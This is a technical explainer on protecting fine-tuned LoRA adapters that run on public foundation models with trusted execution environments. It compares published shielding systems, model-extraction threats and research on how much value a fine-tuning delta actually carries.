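# Keeping fine-tuned adapters secret on a public foundation model

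## What is kept secret when a customized model runs on a public backbone?

A customized AI model is usually trained in two rounds. In the first, pretraining, a developer with a great deal of computing power trains a neural network on an enormous, general body of text or images. This produces a set of weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. In the second, fine-tuning, a company or hobbyist continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, so that the network reviews contracts, sorts support tickets or draws in one illustrator's style. The pretrained model is the backbone of the customized one. Many developers publish their backbones for anyone to download, so a company that builds on one can keep only its own additions secret from competitors.

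Some commercial products are already customized versions of public models. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, made its Tenet model by training the open-weight Kimi K3 further on long legal assignments. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor similarly built its coding model from Kimi K2.5. Cursor continued the model's pretraining on a large body of code, then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

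Pretraining is the expensive part of building a model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with public weights and training data, pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The version with 32 billion parameters took about 56 days to train on 1,024 graphics processors, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million. Pretraining took about 47 of those days. The other nine were spent turning the raw network into a general reasoning assistant, which a company can then adapt to a narrower purpose.

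### The delta, the task head and LoRA

If W is a weight matrix in the backbone and W′ is the same matrix after fine-tuning, their difference is ΔW = W′ − W. The delta is the collection of these differences for all the matrices that fine-tuning changed. Anyone who has the delta can add it to the public backbone to get the customized model, and anyone who has the customized model's weights can subtract the backbone to get the delta. An owner who wants to hide the delta must therefore hide the combined weights as well.

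If fine-tuning changes every weight, the delta is as large as the backbone. The simplest way to make the delta smaller is to keep the backbone unchanged and train only a task head, the last layer or layers of the network. The backbone turns each input into a list of numbers, called features, and the head turns the features into a score for each possible answer. With 4,096 features and ten possible answers, a one-layer head has about 41,000 weights.

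A head can only reweigh what the backbone already computes. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a way to alter the inner layers too at little cost in storage. Their method, low-rank adaptation, replaces a weight matrix with

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

W is the backbone's frozen matrix, with d rows and k columns, so it turns a list of k numbers into a list of d numbers. The adapter consists of two matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, and training changes only these. The owner chooses the rank r, a small whole number, and the constant α sets how strongly the adapter affects the layer's output. For an input x, the backbone computes Wx, while A reduces x to r numbers and B expands those to d numbers. The layer then adds the two results. B starts as all zeros, so the customized model is identical to the backbone at first and diverges from it during training.

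The smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion parameters, gives a sense of the sizes. It has 32 layers. Each contains a query matrix and a value matrix of 4096 by 4096, which belong to the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. At rank 16, an adapter for one such matrix needs 16 × 4096 numbers for B and as many for A, or 16 × 8192 in all. For the 64 matrices together that makes

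64 × 16 × 8192 = 8,388,608

or about 8.4 million parameters. At 16 bits each they fill 17 MB. The backbone at the same precision fills about 14 GB, so the adapter is roughly 0.12% of it. The proportions were more extreme for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters: Hu and colleagues adapted its query and value matrices at rank 4 and shrank the file for each customized version from 350 GB to 35 MB.

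Adapters now tend to be larger than this. *LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, found that adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the layers' other matrices, even with equal numbers of parameters. It counts 0.70 billion parameters in a rank-256 adapter on all the matrices of Llama 3.1 8B, another public model. At rank 16, the adapter would have about 44 million parameters and take up 88 MB. Adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized fine-tuning sets, but fell behind when the data outgrew their capacity. Researchers agree that adapters also fall behind in training that resembles pretraining. Cursor's long stage of training on code is of that sort, so its delta probably would not fit into a few megabytes. The secret part of a product built on a public model is therefore not always as small as a ticket sorter's.

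The owner may want to keep more secret than the numbers in A and B. According to *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?* (Yao, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the owner's confidential assets include the type of adapter, the layers it modifies, its rank, and the earlier version it descends from. The fine-tuning data may be more sensitive than any of these.

### Where the secret can sit

Encryption protects an adapter in storage and in transit, but not while it is in use, because ordinary computation needs both the adapter and the user's input in readable form. The risk to the adapter's owner therefore depends on who controls the machine that holds them.

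The simplest option is for the owner to run the model on their own server. Customers send inputs and receive answers, while the weights stay on the server. Break-ins and dishonest staff are still risks, but customers cannot read the server's memory.

When a customized model runs on a phone or laptop, the user can inspect the memory and analyse the weights at leisure, as *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out. The usual remedy is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of memory and computation that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (Confidential Computing Consortium, 2022) defines a TEE by three assurances: outsiders cannot view the data in use inside it, alter that data, or alter the code that runs there. Outsiders include the machine's operating system, its administrators and its owner. *No Privacy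 Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that running a whole neural network inside a TEE on a device can slow it by up to fifty times. Keeping the private part small is therefore attractive, because it can run inside the TEE while the public backbone runs on the fast processor outside.

The owner can also rent a TEE in somebody else's data centre, but must then keep the adapter secret from the cloud operator as well as the customer. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, Li, Ma and Yan (2026) built a service of this kind. The adapter is stored encrypted in the cloud, and the owner sends the decryption key into the TEE.

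Before sending a key, the owner needs to know that a real TEE is at the other end and that it runs the agreed program. Remote attestation supplies the evidence. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the body that writes the internet's technical standards, distinguishes an Attester, which produces evidence about itself, a Verifier, which appraises the evidence, and a Relying Party, which decides whether to trust the machine. An owner can fill both of the latter roles. In the consortium's example, the exchange goes as follows:

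1. The Verifier opens a secure connection and sends a fresh challenge.
2. The remote machine passes the challenge to its security hardware.
3. The hardware records what software is running and in what state, and signs this record together with the challenge.
4. The Verifier checks the signature and compares the record with the values it expects from the approved program. It also looks for its own challenge in the record, since otherwise the machine could replay an old report from before someone tampered with it.

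If all this is in order, the owner releases the key. The owner must decide what attestation evidence is good enough. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the cloud platform reported that its trusted components were out of date, and the researchers added an exception to their experimental policy to accept it.

TEE designers acknowledge that an attacker may infer a TEE's contents from side channels, such as the chip's power draw or the time an operation takes. The consortium treats long, invasive physical attacks on the chip as out of scope. The discussion below assumes that the hardware resists both kinds of attack.

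### What an attacker may want

RAND's *Model Extraction* describes the main threat as an attacker systematically querying a deployed model and training a clone on the answers. Attackers may aim for different kinds of clone, which *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) orders from most to least exact.

An attacker may want the adapter's exact weights. The model's answers alone generally can't reveal them, because different weights can produce identical behaviour. In many networks, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving those coming out changes no answers, and LoRA's two matrices can be rescaled in a similar way. An attacker who reads the weights from memory does get the exact values, and can use them directly with the public backbone.

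A second goal is to build a copy that gives the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones. At the extreme, the copy would match the original on every possible input, but a more realistic goal is to match it on the kinds of input it receives in use. Such a copy suits someone who plans to attack the original later, because a trick that fools a faithful copy is more likely to fool the hidden model too.

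A competitor may be satisfied with a model that does the same job equally well. Such a competitor doesn't need to reproduce the original's mistakes, and a copy without them would sell better.

Two measurements keep the last two ambitions apart. Agreement is the share of test inputs on which the substitute gives the same answer as the original. Task accuracy is the share on which it gives the correct answer, whatever the original would have said. Suppose that a legal model answers yes or no to the question whether a contract clause limits liability, and that it is right on 90 of 100 test clauses. Two attackers build substitutes:

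| | Right, of the 90 the original got right | Right, of the 10 the original got wrong | Task accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute A | 88 | 1 | 89% | 97% |
| Substitute B | 84 | 8 | 92% | 86% |

With only two possible answers, a substitute agrees with the original when both are right or both are wrong. A agrees on 88 + 9 = 97 clauses and B on 84 + 2 = 86, so B is the worse copy even though it answers more clauses correctly.

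A substitute model's agreement with the original limits how far their accuracies can differ. If the two agree on 97% of inputs, their accuracies can differ by at most three percentage points. Accuracy limits agreement less tightly, since two models that are each right on 90% of inputs may agree on as few as 80% if they never err on the same input. Agreement of 80% with a 90% accurate model is therefore no evidence of copying, because any independently trained model of the same accuracy agrees at least that often. Very high agreement is hard to reach. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the adversary had the original's full training data and training settings, yet the best replica agreed on only 93.4% of inputs.

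How much an attacker learns per query depends on the form of the answer. A classifier first computes a raw score for each option, its logit. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a ticket sorter gives "billing" a logit of 2, "technical" 1 and "other" 0, the probabilities, called soft labels, are 67%, 24% and 9%. Soft labels carry slightly less information than the logits, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The hard label is just "billing", without the runner-up or the margin. An attacker who sees soft labels can train a substitute to reproduce the whole distribution, a technique called distillation.

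Owners often reveal only the hard label, which is the predicted class without its scores. Zhang and colleagues examined 24 popular Android apps, three for each of eight tasks, and all of them returned only labels. A language model's output can similarly range from scores for each possible next token to just the finished text.

Hiding the weights directly prevents only the attacker's first goal, obtaining the exact weights. If the TEE or the server stays secure, nobody can read A and B. But the model must still return answers to paying customers, and an attacker can be one of them. Designers of these systems accept this limit. Zhang and colleagues aim to restrict an attacker to asking questions and seeing labels, and do not try to prevent what the labels reveal. Li and colleagues exclude copying through legitimate outputs from their threat model.

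Secrecy still makes it harder to build a model that gives the same answers. Zhang and colleagues report that an attacker who can see the weights needs hardly any queries, while one who sees only labels usually needs tens of thousands and ends up with a less accurate copy. How much secrecy helps when the backbone is public is an empirical question, because the attacker already has nearly all of the weights and only has to learn the effect of the delta.

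An attacker who wants a model that does the same job may not need the original. A competitor with its own labelled contracts can download the same backbone, fine-tune it and sell the result without ever querying the owner's model.

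## How do existing systems shield only the adapter?

In the simplest design, a fast processor outside the TEE, usually a graphics processor (GPU), computes the backbone's product Wx, and the TEE computes the adapter's product (α/r)BAx. Cai, An and colleagues (2025) used this design to build PKUS, described in *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models*. Organisations with specialist knowledge each load an adapter into their own TEE on somebody else's server, whose GPU runs the backbone for all of them.

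### One token's path through the model

When the model processes a token, the same exchange takes place at every adapted matrix:

1. The GPU sends a copy of the input x to the TEE and starts computing Wx.
2. The TEE computes (α/r)BAx.
3. The TEE sends this product back to the GPU.
4. The GPU adds it to Wx and passes the sum to the next operation.

The TEE does little arithmetic. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, as in the smaller Olmo 3 model, computing Wx takes about 16.8 million multiplications. A rank-16 adapter adds 131,072, less than 1% as many. The messages are also short. At 16 bits per number, x and the reply each take up 8 KB.

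Most of the delay comes from the number of trips, which have to happen one after another because each layer needs the finished output of the layer before it. A layer's query and value matrices receive the same input x, so one trip can serve both, and a 32-layer model with adapters on only those matrices makes 32 trips per token. Current models typically have seven large matrices per layer, with four different inputs among them, so adapters on all seven require four trips per layer, or 128 per token.

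In *SecureInfer*, Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025) measured 0.2 to 0.3 milliseconds to move one array of numbers from the GPU to the main processor, where the TEE runs. At that rate, 128 trips add 26 to 38 milliseconds per token, or five to eight seconds for a 200-token answer, not counting the TEE's own computation.

When PKUS sent a separate message for every adapted matrix, a question-answering request took 124.2 seconds. Running the whole model on the main processor inside TEEs, without the GPU, was faster at 83.8 seconds. Cai and colleagues cut the PKUS time to 10.4 seconds by bundling the messages for neighbouring matrices and letting the GPU work while the TEE was busy.

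They also reduced the number of adapted matrices. Before uploading an adapter, its owner switches off the parts with the smallest weights, a few at a time, as long as accuracy on held-out examples barely changes. This removed 61% to 80% of the adapter's parameters and roughly halved the response time. With all these measures, an average request to Llama 3.2 1B, a small public model, took 8.3 seconds, compared with 5.2 seconds on the GPU alone and 86.2 seconds with everything in the TEE. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning. They measured these times on real secure hardware, an AMD server processor that encrypts a virtual machine's memory.

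### What the traffic reveals

PKUS assumes that the attacker is the server's operator, who cannot read the TEE's memory. But the operator controls the GPU, so they see every x that enters the TEE and every product that leaves it. An operator who sends the TEE a vector with 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere receives the first column of the secret matrix D = (α/r)BA. By repeating this with the 1 in each position, they can recover a 4096 by 4096 D in 4,096 requests and add it to the public W.

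An operator who only watches ordinary traffic can do nearly the same. They collect the inputs as the columns of a matrix X and the replies as the columns of a matrix Y. Because Y = DX, they can calculate

D = YX⁻¹

as soon as they have 4,096 linearly independent inputs. Every token supplies one input to each adapted matrix, so a few thousand words of text might be enough in principle. Real inputs resemble one another, and rounding adds small errors, so an exact result would take more. The attacker can do without an exact result, though, because any part of D that real inputs hardly touch has little effect on the model's answers.

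Returning only the finished sum would not help. If the GPU sends x and Wx to the TEE and the TEE returns Wx + Dx, the operator, who knows W and x, can subtract Wx and again obtain Dx. Keeping A and B secret then protects little, because the operator has their exact product.

Cai and colleagues emphasise that the TEE returns only products, not the adapter's parameters. Their security analysis compares PKUS with cryptographic methods qualitatively. They did not try to reconstruct an adapter from the traffic or copy one through legitimate queries.

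*VeilTune* (2026) provides evidence from a related setting of how much internal values reveal about an adapter. It describes attacks on several cryptographic protocols meant to let a company train a private adapter on someone else's data without the data owner learning the adapter. One protocol, SAP, reveals hidden representations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers. An attacker who merely observed them built an adapter that agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs in SST-2, a benchmark of film-review sentiment. Observing logits alone helped the attacker little or not at all.

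### Masking the traffic

A TEE can hide x by adding a random vector m, called a mask, before sending it out. The GPU multiplies the masked vector by W, and the TEE subtracts the mask's contribution from the reply:

W(x + m) − Wm = Wx

The TEE then adds the adapter's product itself, so the GPU's operator sees neither x nor the adapter's effect on it.

The subtraction works because multiplying by W is linear, so the mask's contribution stays separate from the input's. Subtraction can't remove the mask after a nonlinear step, such as an activation function that sets negative numbers to zero or shrinks them, so the nonlinear steps have to run inside the TEE. The TEE therefore sends out a masked vector for each large multiplication and takes the result back, even for matrices that have no adapter.

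LoRATEE (2025) applies this design to servers that hold many customers' adapters. As Li and colleagues describe it, the TEE holds the private adapters and does the nonlinear operations, the GPU does the backbone's linear operations, and masks protect the data passed between them. LoRATEE also saves time and memory by loading adapters shortly before they are needed and letting similar ones share components. Its evaluation focuses on how efficiently it serves many adapters rather than on attempts to copy one.

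LoRATEE's experiments used a real Nvidia A100 GPU but only simulated the TEE, Intel's SGX. SGX creates protected regions of memory called enclaves. Its simulation mode runs the same program in ordinary memory without isolation or encryption, which leaves out much of what makes an enclave slow. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of whole models in TEEs, lists exiting the enclave and moving data in and out of its limited memory among SGX's sources of overhead. LoRATEE's timings therefore can't establish how fast the design would be on secure hardware.

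Masks have a cost of their own. Computing Wm takes as much work as computing Wx, so the system gains speed only if it prepares the masks and their products in advance. It needs a fresh pair for every token and every matrix. If two inputs go out under the same mask, the attacker can subtract one message from the other:

(x₁ + m) − (x₂ + m) = x₁ − x₂

Anyone who knows x₁ then also knows x₂. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) warns about designs that prepare their noise in advance. Even a fresh mask hides its input completely only if the system uses whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. With ordinary decimals, a small mask would not fully hide a large input.

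Wang, Guan and colleagues argue in *SLIM* that frequent exchanges with the TEE greatly slow schemes with security guarantees, while the existing fast schemes are insecure.

### Leaving some adapters outside

When a model runs on a user's own phone or computer, the attacker is the user. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes shielding only the adapters that would help a thief most, because placing all of a model's adapters in the TEE makes communication too slow.

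During fine-tuning, AegisGuard injects random noise and uses reinforcement learning to rank the adapters by how much they affect the success of model stealing. It places the highest-ranked adapters in the TEE and runs the rest on the GPU, where the user can read their exact values. It then prunes the shielded adapters, which shrinks both their weights and the arrays that pass between the TEE and the GPU.

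AegisGuard responded two to three times faster than earlier designs and used a quarter as much TEE memory. In the copying test, the attacker's substitute was about 39% accurate, roughly the same as when the TEE held every adapter. Wang and colleagues call this black-box-level protection, meaning the exposed adapters gave the attacker no real advantage over someone who could only send queries.

This is evidence that an owner can leave some adapters exposed without making theft easier. It doesn't show that 39% is the most a thief can achieve, since the result depends on the task, the number of queries and the attacker's skill. The ranking also depends on the attack used to produce it, and a different attack might extract more from the adapters that AegisGuard leaves exposed. AegisGuard aims only to match the protection of a fully shielded model, which customers can still try to copy by querying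 it.

### Moving more of the model inside

Nayan and colleagues believe that a language model on a user's device has sensitive parts besides its adapters. Their system, SecureInfer, also puts the attention calculation and the matrices of the attention and feed-forward layers in an SGX enclave. If the backbone is public, most of those matrices are not secret, but running them in the enclave can still be useful because it keeps the intermediate values that would reveal the adapter away from the GPU.

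It is unclear how many of those values stay hidden, because the paper describes the division of labour in two conflicting ways. Its abstract assigns the nonlinear steps to the enclave and leaves other matrix multiplications to the GPU, in encrypted form, but its list of components assigns the activation functions, which are nonlinear, to the GPU. The system uses one-time masks for transfers, and a GPU can't apply an activation function to a masked vector and get a usable result. If the list is right, the GPU must receive some intermediate values unmasked.

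The prototype is a customized LLaMA-2 with only four layers. It needed 118 milliseconds per token, against 57 on the GPU alone and 554 entirely in the TEE, and it used about 1.8 times as much energy per token as the GPU alone. A full-sized model would have many more layers, and so more crossings between the GPU and the TEE. The measurements may also come from a simulated enclave, because Nayan and colleagues report using SGX on a Core i9-14900KF, and Intel removed SGX from its desktop Core processors several generations before that chip.

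Nayan and colleagues tested copying through queries, which the designers of PKUS did not. Their attacker has ordinary user access to the device, collects the model's answers and cannot break into the enclave. With 1,000 queries and no defence, a smaller model, TinyLlama, learned to match 83% of the tokens that the LLaMA-2 model produced. With SecureInfer's defences, it matched 56%. TinyLlama's BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.45 to about 0.11.

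SecureInfer's defences consisted of the enclave and small random changes to the model's outputs. The random changes probably explain the improvement, and an owner could make them on any server without a TEE. The enclave can hardly explain it, because a customer who only sends queries gets the same answers wherever the multiplications take place, and Nayan and colleagues found that the three arrangements produced nearly identical logits. They did not test the enclave with unaltered outputs, which would have separated the two effects. They also did not repeat the test on classifiers, where undefended models were even easier to copy, with two substitutes agreeing with the original on 94% and 99% of inputs.

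### Shipping altered weights with a key

LoREnc, a system by Ahn and colleagues, alters the weights before they reach the user's device and gives authorised users a key that restores them. This avoids a constant exchange with the TEE.

LoREnc uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. It removes the strongest few patterns, four by default, from each backbone matrix W. The device receives W − L, where L is the sum of the removed patterns. Without L, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 produces shapeless pictures, and GPT-2 repeats itself.

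A working adapter now has to supply L as well as the owner's changes, so it becomes L + BA (with the scaling constant absorbed into B). LoREnc decomposes this sum in turn and sets aside its strongest four patterns, K, as the restoration key. The remainder,

E = L + BA − K

goes to the device as the encrypted adapter. LoREnc also multiplies E's two factors by a random rotation and its inverse, which disguises them but leaves their product unchanged. A user with the key recovers the customized weights exactly:

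(W − L) + E + K = W + BA

Ahn and colleagues assume an attacker who has the altered backbone and the encrypted adapters but not the keys. In their first test, the attacker fine-tuned the altered Stable Diffusion on up to 100,000 examples. This raised the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture fits its description, from 0.118 to 0.231, still below the original's 0.267. In the second test, the attacker used Spectral DeTuning, which compares many customized versions of a model to estimate the backbone they share, but this also failed to recover the original weights accurately.

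Both tests concern the theft of the backbone, which LoREnc treats as secret. An attacker who can download W has no need to restore it and can simply add E to it. How good the result is depends on how much of the adapter went into the key. Take a tiny example with

L = [10 0; 0 0] and BA = [0 0; 0 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Their sum is [10 0; 0 1], and its strongest pattern, K, is [10 0; 0 0]. What remains is E = [0 0; 0 1], the owner's adapter in full. Real adapters overlap with the backbone's strongest patterns, so some of their content would end up in K, and a very strong adapter might lose most of it. But if the backbone's patterns are much stronger than the adapter's, as one would expect after light fine-tuning, E contains most of the adapter. Ahn and colleagues did not test this attack, although Stable Diffusion 1.5 is itself a public model.

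Experiments also give reason for caution about altered weights. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues defeated several other lightweight disguises by comparing the disguised weights with the public model they came from.

LoREnc's experiments assume a TEE. In a standard benchmark app on a Samsung phone, one block of the image generator took 0.463 seconds with LoREnc and 0.462 without it. The difference reflects the slightly larger adapter and leaves out any time added by a TEE. In the published procedure, an authorised user obtains the keys from the TEE and combines them with the weights as the model runs. If they are combined in ordinary memory, the user can read the result. If K stays in the TEE, it acts as another low-rank adapter, with the same crossings and the same leak. Ahn and colleagues excluded physical side channels and direct leaks of the keys, and did not test copying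 through legitimate queries.

### When splitting the model makes sense

Models are usually split because TEEs are slow, but the slowdown can come from the protection itself or from moving work off a GPU. PKUS ran 10 to 17 times slower with the whole model in a TEE, mainly because the backbone moved from a GPU to the main processor. The protection itself slows a model much less. *Confidential LLM Inference* puts the overhead for complete language models at about 4–5% on SGX and 5–10% on Intel TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine and which Li and colleagues use for their service. On Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU with its own TEE, the overhead is 4–8%.

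An owner who can rent such a GPU may therefore do better to put the whole model inside its TEE. The intermediate values then stay there too and don't need masking. Cai and colleagues object that a GPU's TEE forms a single protected domain, so it can't keep several owners' adapters apart or let one owner withdraw theirs separately. The H100 also leaves its own memory unencrypted. The case for splitting the model is stronger on phones and ordinary computers, whose GPUs generally lack a TEE, but there the user can watch all the traffic.

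| System | Assumed attacker | Hidden | Visible to the attacker | Tested | Excluded or not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKUS | Server operator | Adapter weights | Backbone, unmasked inputs and adapter products | Accuracy; speed on real AMD hardware | Reconstruction from traffic; copying through queries |
| LoRATEE | Whoever controls the GPU | Adapters, nonlinear steps, unmasked features | Backbone, masked features | Mainly efficiency with many adapters, in simulated SGX | Speed and isolation on real SGX hardware |
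| AegisGuard | Device user | Adapters rated most useful to a thief | Backbone, remaining adapters | Accuracy of stolen copies; speed; TEE memory | Protection beyond that of a fully shielded model |
| SecureInfer | Device user with query access | Adapters, attention and feed-forward matrices | Answers; possibly some intermediate values | Speed; energy; copying with 1,000 queries and altered outputs | Break-in to the enclave; copying with unaltered outputs |
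| LoREnc | Holder of the files without the keys | Strongest patterns of the backbone, restoration keys | Altered backbone, encrypted adapters | Restoring the backbone; speed on a phone without the TEE's cost | Side channels; leaked keys; a public backbone; copying through queries |

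## How much of a customized model's value lies in the delta?

The designers of these systems hide the delta because they believe it contains what the owner stands to lose. Li and colleagues, who built the service on Intel TDX, write that a private adapter "embodies task data, training investment, and proprietary capability". In *Gecko*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) take the same view of task heads. In their example, anyone can run a public image encoder on a chest X-ray, but only the server's private predictor turns the features into a diagnosis of pneumonia. In *CoreGuard*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) point out that a proprietary backbone is itself the main asset, so the belief only makes sense when the backbone is public.

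### Improvement, replacement cost and lifetime

A delta's value depends on three quantities:

- **Improvement:** how much better the customized model does the job than the backbone would without the delta. A fair comparison gives the backbone a good prompt, because a competitor would write one too.
- **Replacement cost:** what somebody else would have to spend on data, computing and staff to get the same improvement.
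- **Lifetime:** how long the advantage lasts before a better public backbone catches up.

Suppose a company sorts a million support tickets a year and loses $1 on each one it misroutes. The bare backbone routes 70% of tickets correctly, the backbone with a careful prompt 85%, and the customized model 93%. The delta saves $230,000 a year compared with the bare backbone, but only $80,000 compared with the prompted one.

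A competitor of the same size might get 2,000 tickets labelled for $4,000 and train an equally good adapter for another $100. The owner's delta still accounts for the full $80,000, because the owner would lose that sum without it. But the competitor has no reason to pay more than $4,100 for it, except to save time. Many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour, so the competitor doesn't need the owner's.

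A stolen delta is worth at most the smaller of vT and C to the competitor, where v is the improvement's value per year, T is its lifetime in years and C is the replacement cost. If a new public backbone reached 92% with just a prompt, v would fall from $80,000 to $10,000, even though the delta is unchanged.

### How little a backbone may need to learn

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) make the best-known argument that deltas are easy to produce. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. They fine-tuned LLaMa 65B, an early open model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts paired with answers. They picked 750 of these from websites such as Stack Exchange and wrote the other 250 themselves.

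Human judges compared the resulting model with others on 300 new prompts. They rated its answers equal to or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading commercial model, in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer it to Alpaca 65B, which was fine-tuned from the same base model on 52 times as many examples. If the hypothesis holds for a company's task, a competitor could probably rebuild the delta by spending a few weeks carefully writing training examples.

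However, preference ratings reward good style and may miss wrong answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the same answers by overall preference, it chose the LIMA copy's answers 84% of the time.

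Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the mistakes by type. The improvement in formatting levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as they added more. Across several tasks, accuracy P followed a power law in the number of examples D:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

The constant b differs between models and tasks. If it were 5, for example, a competitor aiming for 80% of the owner's accuracy would need 0.8⁵, or about a third, of the owner's data. The last gains in accuracy require the most data, so the delta is harder to replace when the owner's customers insist on those gains.

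In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested how much a language model gains from changing only its final output layer. This was enough to make a raw model safe and keep its language free of abuse, but it left a gap on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A small secret head may therefore contain everything that matters for a classifier, but it can't hold everything that fine-tuning adds to a language model.

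### Measuring the missing information

Both sides of this debate had used words like "knowledge" loosely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a measurement. They define the complexity of a task T, given a backbone with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that uses the backbone and scores at least δ:

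C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

The program may contain a prompt, some training examples or an adapter, all compressed as far as possible. Standard software libraries don't count toward its length. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so the researchers built many programs and reported the shortest ones they found for each score.

The raw pretrained models in the experiment solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of only 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. A program that small cannot hold even a rank-1 adapter for one of the model's large matrices, so it almost certainly consisted of a compressed prompt or a few compressed examples. About 150 KB raised the score to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. In general, prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, small sets of training examples in the middle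 range, and LoRA adapters among the longest.

Given these figures, measuring a delta's improvement from a raw backbone could overstate its value. Much of the apparent gain may come from getting the model to answer in the expected way, which a few hundred bytes can do. The gap was smaller still for backbones that had already had general post-training, as most public chat models have. For those, programs longer than about 1.25 KB made little difference on GSM8K or on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The backbones' developers had included training data for both benchmarks, which probably explains part of the effect, whereas a company's private contracts would not be in anyone's public training set.

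The length of a program is also a poor measure of the work needed to find it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the finished program, not the search that produced it. An owner may spend months finding the thousand examples that work best. Some gains also did need a lot of information. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, kept improving on GSM8K until the program reached about 6.2 GB.

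### Compressing a finished delta

If fine-tuning adds little information, it should be possible to compress the delta after training. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, reduced each number in it to a single bit. Their method keeps only the sign of each change and gives all the changes in a matrix the same size:

Δ̂ = α · sign(Δ)

where α starts as the average absolute value of the entries in Δ. For the changes 0.002, −0.001, 0.003 and −0.002, α is 0.002 and the compressed version is 0.002, −0.002, 0.002 and −0.002. A short distillation run then adjusts α for each matrix so that the compressed model's logits match the original's.

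Liu and colleagues compressed the deltas of 17 fine-tuned models and found little loss in performance. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the TruthfulQA score fell from 45.3 to 45.0, and the GSM8K score fell from 22.7% to 20.2%. The backbone scored 13.6% on GSM8K, so the compressed delta kept nearly three quarters of the gain from fine-tuning.

The compressed delta has low precision but not low rank. When Liu and colleagues approximated the same delta with rank-16 matrices, GSM8K accuracy dropped to about 5%, below the backbone's. At one bit per weight, the delta for a 7-billion-parameter model also takes up more than 0.8 GB, almost fifty times the size of the 17 MB adapter in the earlier example.

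The training data can hold the same secret in far fewer bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compare a one-bit delta for SmolLM3, which would take up 3 billion bits, with their largest fine-tuning set, which takes up about 30 million. Anyone with the data, the backbone and the training recipe can produce a delta that does the same job. An owner who locks the adapter in a TEE but leaves the training examples on a shared drive can therefore still lose the secret.

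Heavier training makes deltas harder to compress. In *D-QRELO*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 100,000 and 14 million examples from one collection of mathematics problems. The average change per weight grew from 0.0005 to 0.0021, and its pattern became more complex. They then applied BitDelta to five extensively fine-tuned models, which lost an average of 56% of their improvement over the backbone. After compression, a Qwen3 8B model trained on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from 45.6% to 8.1% on AIME, a competition for strong school mathematicians, barely above the backbone's 7.8%.

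Their own method keeps the one-bit version and adds a low-rank correction for the remaining error. This shrank the delta to an eighth of its original size and lost only 6% of the improvement. So these deltas were still quite redundant, but far less so than the 2024 results suggested.

A complicated delta is not necessarily expensive to replace. The mathematics problems in that experiment come from a public dataset, OpenMathInstruct-2. A competitor could download all 14 million and pay only for the training run.

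### When a small adapter is enough

The rank-16 approximation's failure doesn't prove that the task needs a high-rank change. LoRA trains under the low-rank limit from the start, so it can find a solution that suits the limit, whereas a later approximation compresses a solution found without it.

Early comparisons still favoured full fine-tuning for difficult material. Liu and colleagues cite work by Biderman and others in which LoRA did significantly worse on mathematics and programming. They also examined 2,307 documented models on a public leaderboard, and fewer than a fifth of the developers reported using LoRA alone.

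Experiments by Thinking Machines in 2025 narrowed the disagreement. LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning only when the training data exceeded the adapter's capacity. In reinforcement learning, LoRA kept up even at rank 1, plausibly because each attempt at a problem produces only a score, which contains much less information than a page of text.

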